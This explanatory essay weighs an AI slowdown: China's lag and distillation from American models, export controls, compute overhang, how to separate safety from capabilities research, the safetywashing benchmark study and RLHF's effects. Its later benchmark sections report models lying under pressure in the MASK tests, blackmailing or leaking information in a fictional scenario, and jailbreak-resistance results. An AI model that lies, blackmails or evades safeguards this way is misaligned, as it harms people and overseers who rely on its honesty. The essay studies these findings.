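China is fairly close behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps from four to 14 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the lag at three to six months. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at only 2.7%. These figures are compatible, since even a small difference in scores can take months to close.

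China may not be able to keep up its pace alone. In late 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't follow American work. It called following this work "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies can buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price, and pick up research ideas that others have published, leaked or stolen.

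The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that leading American companies had about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimated that distillation let Chinese companies close half of that gap. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole closes slightly more.

This calculation describes a situation nobody has observed, and its result depends heavily on the ratio of computing power. The AI Futures Project has used a ratio of five for the two countries as a whole. On the same trend, that ratio would produce a lead of about 7.5 months, which is close to the actual gap and leaves almost nothing for drafting to explain. A national total may be the wrong comparison, because each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses. Even so, the doubling from 6 or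 7 months to 13 or 14 is much less certain than it looks.

Other evidence also suggests that drafting matters. Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says Chinese companies are close behind America because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in emphasising copying. Moonshot, one of the companies accused, denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay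 flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

#### What an American slowdown would do to the lead

ChinaTalk considered two ways to slow down. If American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI to automate research, they would lose much of their lead, but probably not all of it. If they kept building models but delayed their release, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the lead might hold or even grow. But delayed releases would do much less to give safety researchers more time at each level of capability.

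How far giving up computing power would set American companies back depends on how many months of lead that power provides. If 16 times as much computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about three months (16 is four doublings, and 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25), and American companies that gave up half of theirs would lose about half of their present lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, valued a tenfold advantage at one to two years, or roughly four to seven months per doubling. At the top of that range, giving up half would wipe out the whole lead. The same post argued that ordinary safety rules would have far too small an effect to decide the race, but a deliberate slowdown is meant to have a larger one.

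Chinese companies' reliance on American work wouldn't protect America's lead during a long stop. They could follow that work until it stopped, then continue on their own. Taken at face value, ChinaTalk's figures suggest that they would take 13 or 14 months, instead of 6 or 7, to pass America if it stopped completely. That is enough time for a short pause, but far too little for the many years that Lifland thinks alignment may need, unless China slowed down as well.

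#### Cutting China off

The United States is now trying to make Chinese companies work without American help. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented computing power made up about a fifth of China's total, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. One source told Reuters that the rule could delay the next flagship model from Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

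These are early predictions, and the American government may not enforce the rule. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* described possible ways around it, such as renting through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan. Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways past them.

If the restrictions work, America's lead will grow, leaving it more room to slow down safely. But Chinese progress will also depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

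#### Would China choose to slow down?

Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for pacing, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

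China has slowed its AI companies for its own reasons. In 2023, the companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Most of the testing that regulators now require concerns political and social content. Regulators may become more interested in hacking once a Chinese model can hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, and one American think tank expects that to happen around February 2027. China has shown little sign that it would slow down at America's request, though there is some reason to think it might after a scare of its own.

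Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that what China does depends partly on what America does. They show how a country might weigh its choices using invented payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
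| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0). In the right column, it should race only if it expects its rival to race (racing then gets it 1 rather than 0, but otherwise 3 rather than 5). The right column reflects their view that a race is dangerous even for the winner, that a small lead may not bring dominance, and that cooperation reduces the risks. If they are right, what matters most is whether each country believes the other will race, and a government that announces it is racing gives its rival a reason to race too.

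They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is *certain* to race, a case they consider unrealistic. Under the payoffs they assign, racing would be the better choice in that case, but they note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, a difference those payoffs don't reflect. Someone convinced that China will race regardless can therefore accept most of their argument and still oppose an American slowdown.

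### Could progress jump after a pause?

Chips would keep improving during a pause on large training runs. When the pause ended, developers could immediately use the accumulated computing power, which AI safety researchers call an overhang, to train much larger models. If capabilities then jumped, researchers might have less time with models near the dangerous level than if there had been no pause.

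*Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that for this argument to hold, most alignment progress would have to come from studying nearly superhuman models, and the rebound after a pause would have to be so fast that researchers ended up knowing less at each capability level than if nobody had paused. If the last stage before superintelligence would normally take two years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for researchers to lose much time. The author doubts that they could, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms and supporting equipment, and many improvements have to come one after another.

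That reply is weaker for chips if companies can keep selling access to existing models, as most current proposals would allow. Running those models also takes computing power, so chip production might hardly fall. A treaty like the MIRI draft, which also controls chips and restricts research, would leave a smaller overhang than a pause on training alone.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. After a pause, progress might resume at its old rate, or it might catch up with where it would have been. If everyone in the invented example pauses for the first 12 months and progress then resumes at the old rate, the dangerous level arrives in month 36 and researchers reach 60 units (36 + 24). If progress catches up completely, the dangerous level still arrives in month 24 and researchers reach at most 48 units, or fewer if they need time with each model. AI Impacts expects the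 result to fall between these extremes but doesn't know where. It also matters whether governments lift the limits suddenly or gradually.

History provides little evidence, because countries have rarely paused an important technology together. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship construction, and the American navy grew enormously after it lapsed. But the country was at war by then, which would explain the growth without any overhang.

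This objection applies less to pacing than to a pause, because developers keep using new computing power as it becomes available and so have less to catch up on.

### What would a delay cost?

Slowing AI development would also delay any benefits it brings. Supporters of fast development hope for cures, economic growth and longer lives, and even a short delay could make these come too late for some people. Advanced AI might also reduce other risks to humanity by more than the risk it creates.

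Caution has led to deaths before. According to Grace's AI Impacts essay, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that a government can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that a temporary restriction can last much longer than it should.

People would lose less if AI were slowed than if it were given up, because they could keep using existing models and would eventually get most of the later benefits. After a catastrophe, they might never get them. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points (60 million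 ÷ 8 billion). Counting future generations would make the necessary reduction smaller. But anyone who expects the delay to leave the risk unchanged, because a rival will carry on or because safety research will stall without better models, would reject it even if the benefits of AI were modest.

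## Can research be sorted into safety and capabilities?

A slowdown that spared safety research would work only if someone could tell safety research from capabilities research. Filters for harmful requests are easy to classify, but people disagree about work such as studying the inside of a neural network, which could help developers control a model or build a better one.

People commonly sort research into safety and capabilities in four ways: by how much the work adds to safety compared with capability, by which property of the AI system it improves, by the researcher's goal, and by what happens when others use the result. These methods often produce different results, and none suits every purpose.

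### Where differential progress comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed sorting technologies this way in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that governments could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. For some technologies, such as nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach might be fatal. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others.

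In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to arrive before new biological weapons. He thought work that helped attack and defence equally was neutral for security, unless a responsible country gained an advantage over its enemies by doing it.

Even whole technologies can be hard to sort. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against many other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually. The signatories of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* wanted to prohibit it until it was safe. Someone could reach either position from Bostrom's principle, depending on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. *Differential technological development: some early thinking*, an online essay, used a simple model in which speeding up AI could easily reduce the total risk of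 the most extreme catastrophes. Different guesses about a few numbers that are very hard to estimate reversed the result.

### Comparing safety gained with capability gained

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) applied differential progress to individual research papers. They argued that a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user. So if a method improves a safety score by making the model more intelligent, the method's overall effect on safety is unclear.

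Hendrycks and Mazeika compared three models on a chart of safety and general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on capabilities, so it is a clear improvement in safety. Model C scores higher than A on both, so the work that produced it has a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities balance", which means making a model safer than an equally capable model would be by default. They suggested that more cautious researchers should try not to raise capabilities at all.

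Their main example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it trained on so that a person can step in. They plotted how accurately various models classified pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against how well the same models detected anomalies. More accurate models were generally better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a more accurate model, without making it safer than other models of the same accuracy. But some methods improved detection without substantially raising accuracy, so researchers can make separate progress on safety in at least this case.

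Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose that each extra point of accuracy normally comes with half a point of anomaly detection.

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in detection | Detection gain expected from accuracy | Extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Separate detector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New training method | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The larger model doesn't improve the balance. The new training method improves it most, so someone who wanted the best balance would choose that. But it also raises accuracy as much as the larger model does, so someone who wanted no capabilities externality would choose the separate detector. Dividing the safety gain by the accuracy gain wouldn't decide between them, because the ratio for the separate detector would be 2 divided by 0. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the word "ratio" loosely.

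They advised measuring how much a method improves a safety goal, and then whether anyone could use it to raise general capabilities. For the second measurement they suggested scores such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari video games. This is more objective than asking researchers what they intended. But it only detects effects that show up in the chosen scores, and an idea may not prove useful for capabilities until years later.

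Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable models. That reply is weaker during a slowdown, when others may not be building them.

### Which property of the system improves?

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) objected to sorting research by whether it makes AI systems more aligned or more capable, because alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. Testers can try to measure how aligned and how capable a model is at a given time, but a research finding can affect both properties in many models, long after its publication.

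Ngo expected major discoveries about neural networks to have many uses, just as physicists who studied the motion of the stars eventually found laws that also governed objects on Earth. Even MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, thought its theoretical research on agents might advance capabilities, so it kept that research secret.

He added that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. People who think alignment is very hard, such as Yudkowsky, are more likely to consider most existing research useless or harmful. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by contrast, has defended research on human-feedback training. Ngo also pointed out that most machine learning research improves performance on some narrow task and is unlikely to affect general AI much. He called this "applications research" and thought it was very misleading to compare the numbers of alignment and capabilities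 researchers without this category.

The name of a property can also be too broad to show whether work on it is safety or capabilities research. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness, which sounds like a safety goal, into accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy clearly makes the model more capable, so they recommended that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty instead.

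#### Ngo's replacement

Ngo proposed looking at what researchers study and how. In his definition, alignment research has two typical features:

- It concerns worst-case behaviour. Most machine learning researchers try to improve a model's average performance, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent rare but serious misbehaviour, especially when the model expects nobody to notice.
- It aims at scientific understanding, particularly of what happens inside a model. Ngo thinks that people can't work out a model's motives from its behaviour alone.

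Ngo treats these as matters of degree. Building ever larger models is at the capabilities end, because it is engineering that improves average performance. "Agent foundations", the kind of theory MIRI worked on, is at the alignment end. He acknowledges that the exact position of each field is subjective.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws a similar distinction between mainstream AI researchers, who report a system's average performance, and safety researchers, who have to rule out harmful behaviour even when an attacker is trying to cause it. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, a safety researcher should be most interested in the 0.1% it fails.

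Navaie, working alone, also checked ten alignment papers and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from 17% to 69%. Even so, much of what people call alignment research may not fit Ngo's definition well.

One reader of Ngo's post suggested replacing "worst-case" with "robust". A fragile method is good enough if developers can fix the system after each failure, but they need a robust one if they can't tolerate even a single failure. The reader noted that research on a model's internals can be superficial, for instance if it finds only that changing some setting raises performance. The reader also wanted alignment research to study people as well as AI, since people are often confused about their own preferences. The reader agreed with Ngo that much of this work would be useful for capabilities too, so the definition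 identifies research that alignment particularly needs without separating it from research that helps build more capable models.

### What is the researcher trying to do?

Another reader of Ngo's post preferred to define alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AI aligned. This reader thought motives would be easier to judge than long-term effects, because people usually state their goals. The reader mainly wanted to persuade people who spend their days planning how to train more powerful AI to consider whether it would be aligned instead.

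Ngo replied with some cases that are awkward for the reader's definition. A researcher may only want to understand how neural networks work. A team may train a frontier model to study it for alignment, and under that definition the training would be alignment research. Ngo guessed that some of the people who build Anthropic's largest models have this aim.

Ngo also worried that funders would favour people who said the right things. His example was Chris Olah, who is well known for his research on the inside of neural networks and co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that he cared about alignment, but still couldn't tell how much of his motivation was concern and how much was curiosity. A stranger reading Olah's papers would know even less. The reader, despite defending the motive test, replied that funders should judge whether a proposal is useful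 for alignment, whatever the applicant's intentions.

### What will other people do with the result?

Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argued that no technical result in AI safety is certain to help humanity, because that depends on who uses it and for what. He gave three examples:

- Obedience: an AI that does what its user intends can help that user build a dangerous AI, for example by writing code.
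- Interpretability: developers who understand the inside of a model can improve it faster, which may intensify a race.
- Truthfulness: an AI that gives true answers will also give them to someone who is building an unsafe AI.

Critch thinks advances in safety almost always bring powerful AI sooner. When researchers find a better way to make AI do what people want, companies use it to release products and speed up their own developers. He doesn't assume sooner is always worse, because if powerful AI arrives later, there might be an overhang of computing power.

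Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) supported part of this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*, pointing out that an AI has to be fairly well aligned with someone before that person can reliably use it for harm. How much a technique raises the risk also depends on who can apply it. People need permission to retrain a model to use human-feedback training on it, and access to its internal workings to alter them directly. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone both kinds of access.

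They were less worried about research on robustness, which is meant to stabilise a model's existing behaviour rather than give it new goals. They examined only a few techniques and called their conclusions speculative.

Partial success at alignment might be particularly risky. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the researcher David Krueger described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to make money before it becomes trustworthy, so companies are tempted to deploy it too early. If he is right, some alignment research could temporarily raise the risk, even if enough of it would eventually lower the risk.

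Readers of Critch's post raised some good objections. One wrote that if an obedient AI helps someone cause a disaster, alignment has succeeded and something else has failed. Making AI more obedient could still reduce total risk, even if some people misused it. Another reader compared Critch's argument to pointing out that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres, which is true, but engineers only need them to be close enough.

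These objections leave Critch's main claim intact, since he was arguing against a guarantee, but they show that his claim is a poor reason to give up safety research. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment methods could help censors, rejected a halt to alignment research because badly aligned systems also harm people.

### Three cases

The table applies all four tests to three kinds of research that people usually call safety work.

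| Test | Interpretability | AI-assisted oversight | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gained compared with capability gained | Safety, if it helps to catch failures without raising capabilities | Could go either way, depending on how it changes each score | Can't be applied, because neither score changes |
| Property that improves | Neither at first, possibly both later | Both | Neither |
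| Researcher's motive | Safety for some, curiosity for others | Safety for some, better training data for others | Usually safety |
| Effect once others use it | Better checks on models, but perhaps faster development | Better supervision, but also more capable products | Depends on who learns the result and what they do |

#### Interpretability

Working out how a network reaches its answers doesn't change the network, so it doesn't by itself make the network safer or more capable. Someone may later use the finding to detect a deceptive model. Someone else may use it to make a model more capable through activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers could measure the safety and capability gains from either use, but measuring the gains from one use wouldn't reveal the gains from the other.

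Ngo's definition is more favourable to interpretability, because it counts understanding as a goal in itself. He puts "mechanistic" interpretability, which tries to reconstruct how a network computes its outputs, closer to the alignment end than work that only looks for particular concepts inside a network.

#### AI-assisted oversight

In scalable oversight research, people use AI to help them check the work of other AI. Ngo cites a study in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Correcting the errors gives the next model more accurate information about what people want, so it is less likely to learn the wrong goal. It also improves the company's product.

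Researchers could compare the gains by training one model on the corrected data and another on the original data, then testing both for harmful behaviour and general ability. The result might depend on which errors the critics found. Fixing wrong answers in mathematics would mostly raise capability, while finding answers that had deceived the human raters would do more for safety. Scalable oversight is also in the middle of Ngo's spectrum. Someone who opposed any capabilities externality would probably reject much of this work, even if it improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

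#### Dangerous-capability evaluation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count risk evaluation, which includes testing whether a model can hack a network, as a large part of technical safety research. Such testing makes a model neither more aligned nor more capable, so two of the four criteria for sorting research can't classify it. Ngo's definition only partly fits such work, since evaluators look for the worst a model can do but usually don't explain how the model does it.

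The value of an evaluation depends almost entirely on how people use its results. Publishing them can warn governments and customers. If only one company sees them, it may fix the problem, ignore it, or treat the score as a target. Evaluators may also develop better tools for getting the most out of a model, which its developer could then use in a product. The results themselves can also contain information useful for capabilities, which was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for redacting METR's findings.

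### When each test is useful

Researchers deciding what to work on can learn something by asking what their own motive is, because they don't have to convince anyone else of the answer. Motive is much less useful to a funder or a regulator, because anyone can claim to care about safety. A company that wants to train a larger model, for example, has an incentive to say it needs the model for safety research.

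The terms "alignment" and "capability" are best used to describe AI systems. Ngo's version is more useful for planning research because a funder can ask whether a project addresses worst-case behaviour and whether it tries to explain that behaviour. A project that does badly on these two questions may still be worth funding. When a reader objected that moving from scalable oversight to agent foundations might be harmful, Ngo agreed that funders should also consider whether the research is feasible.

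Comparing gains works best when researchers have several methods for the same safety goal and can measure each method's side effects before publishing. It would help a team choose between two anomaly detectors, but not between an anomaly detector and a hacking evaluation.

The likely effects of research matter most when someone has to decide whether to publish a method, release a model's weights or give outsiders access. They are also the hardest to predict, so they would be a poor basis for a legal definition of safety research. An inspector can check how much computing power a project used or who received its results, but not how other people will use its ideas in five years.

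## How much does safety research advance capabilities?

Nobody has measured how much safety research as a whole speeds up capabilities research. Related studies have measured whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. The best evidence about the effect of safety research itself is a single case, training from human feedback, and people still disagree about how much it advanced capabilities.

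### The safetywashing study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests that researchers use to compare models) measured anything different from general ability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model, watch its safety scores go up and advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". Their method had four steps:

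1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. This gave them a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varied most from model to model. This sum is the model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation in the whole table. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
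4. They arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two scores rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

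Here is an invented example with five models, where rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank on safety benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank on safety benchmark Y | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

On benchmark X, only D and E have changed places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark Y, the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Five models are far too few for a real study. Randomly shuffling the safety ranks would give a correlation of 0.3 or more in 41 of the 120 possible orders, and 0.9 or more in only 5.

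Ren and colleagues found correlations from strongly positive to strongly negative:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
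| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, the first four safety benchmarks look like capability benchmarks themselves. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

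"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied were closely tied to general capabilities and training compute, and that people couldn't reliably predict these correlations by argument alone. For example, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both supposed to be about machine ethics, but ETHICS mostly tests a model's knowledge of morality, while MACHIAVELLI tests its behavior.

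Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a penalty for uncertainty, even when the uncertainty is justified. For example, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while an equally well calibrated model that is always 90% confident gets a penalty of only 0.09.

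### What a high correlation does and doesn't show

A safety benchmark can correlate strongly with capabilities and still measure something that matters for safety. For example, a model that misunderstands instructions can hurt people, and more capable models may misunderstand less often. If so, the correlation shows that ordinary progress in capabilities is already helping with this problem. Ren and colleagues would take that as a reason for safety researchers to work on other problems, which is sensible.

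The correlation also doesn't measure how safe the models are. All five models in the example could comply with most harmful requests, and the correlation for benchmark X could still be 0.9. A correlation can also be high despite an important exception, as on benchmark X, where the most capable model is less safe than the second most capable.

A benchmark that misleads in comparisons between different models may be fine for comparing two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they doubt that people would follow a rule about proper use once a benchmark became popular. They say that Google DeepMind reported a bias test as a safety result even though the test's creators had intended it only as a comparison for another test.

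A low correlation isn't proof of quality either. A benchmark that gave out scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

Ren and colleagues studied whether more capable models get better safety scores. The main limitation here is that they didn't apply a safety technique to a model and measure how much more capable it became. We can use their results to decide which safety claims to distrust, but not to estimate how many months of capabilities progress safety researchers have caused.

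### Newer measurements

The 2024 study used models like Llama-2 and Llama-3, which are much weaker than today's. Nobody seems to have repeated it with the same method on 2026 models, but several newer studies are relevant to parts of it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) tested honesty separately from accuracy by pressuring models to lie and checking whether they contradicted their own stated beliefs. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute knew more but were, if anything, more likely to say things they believed were false. This fits the earlier distinction between what models know and what they do. Sehwag and colleagues found no such trend in their tests with harmful tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both rated highly for general capability, but Claude was much less likely to use the harmful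 tool.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. When the researchers scored models on both kinds of record, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation was 0.16.

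They also found that these correlations can change a lot as more models are added. That correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they had only nine models. Another test gave models the chance to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario. More capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this shrank to −0.16 across 40. The smaller figure is uncertain enough that the original could still be right. The 2024 study's sample of 26 chat models is also small, so it is safer to rely on its very high and very low correlations than on the ones in the middle.

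A newer complication is that safety scores can depend on safeguards outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because their companies' filters blocked every attack before it reached the model. Any correlation between those scores and capability would partly reflect the filters.

### Training from human feedback

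Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that made AI more useful. Paul Christiano and others developed it at OpenAI from 2017, partly as a first step towards harder alignment methods. They expected people would need to supervise advanced AI by judging its actions, and wanted to get the simplest version of this supervision working.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on answers written by about 40 contractors, who then ranked the model's own answers. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these rankings and supplied the reward for the final stage of training.

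The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3's original training (60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640). Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

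InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. On tasks where it was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it would usually follow a harmful instruction. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

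Whether InstructGPT was more *capable* than GPT-3 depends on the measure. It did slightly worse on several standard language tests, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and were able to reduce. A capabilities score like the one in the 2024 study might therefore have shown little or no gain. But a customer could get better answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size, and making AI do the same job more cheaply counts as capabilities progress. So benchmarks can fail to detect the kind of side effect that people worry about.

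#### Did it do more harm than good?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months. Christiano defended his work on RLHF soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially yet, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

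A critic in the comments found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he guessed had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had already become.

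Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic guessed that total investment in AI was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The critic also thought the $10 billion would do more damage per dollar than average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI.

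Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided some evidence a few weeks later. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable, and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But he was relying on another commenter's guess about the training. Comparing OpenAI's models from before and after RLHF is also inconclusive, because OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

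Another reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing for safety, because other people would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it sped up capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has effects even if someone else would have done it later, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma is too simple, but his point about timing also applies to the harms. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward, they also brought forward the products it made possible.

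All these figures are guesses from an online discussion, and Christiano was judging his own work. Losing a few weeks would matter little if RLHF really helped with alignment. The estimates mostly leave out the effects that are hardest to count, such as new people and companies entering the field because of ChatGPT. Human feedback also doesn't account for all the later gains from reinforcement learning, since much of that training relies on automatic checks instead.

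### Should safety research stop because it helps companies deploy AI?

Some people think cases like RLHF show that safety research is harmful in general. They argue that obvious failures, such as a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, keep companies from selling a product. Once safety researchers fix those failures, companies can sell the product and spend the income on more powerful AI, even though worse and less obvious failures may remain. This argument is similar to Krueger's "ditch of danger", but it goes further and concludes that safety researchers should stop.

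*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper about what might follow human-level AI, describes a similar obstacle inside companies. Developers can't effectively automate their own research with a system they can't control, so alignment problems may slow capabilities research directly, and solving them would remove that obstacle.

The argument can be right even when the research works. In a hypothetical example, safety research reduces the chance that a deployed system causes a disaster from 20% to 5%.

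| Company | Safety research? | Chance it deploys | Chance of disaster if deployed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Cautious | Yes | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Reckless | No | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Reckless | Yes | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

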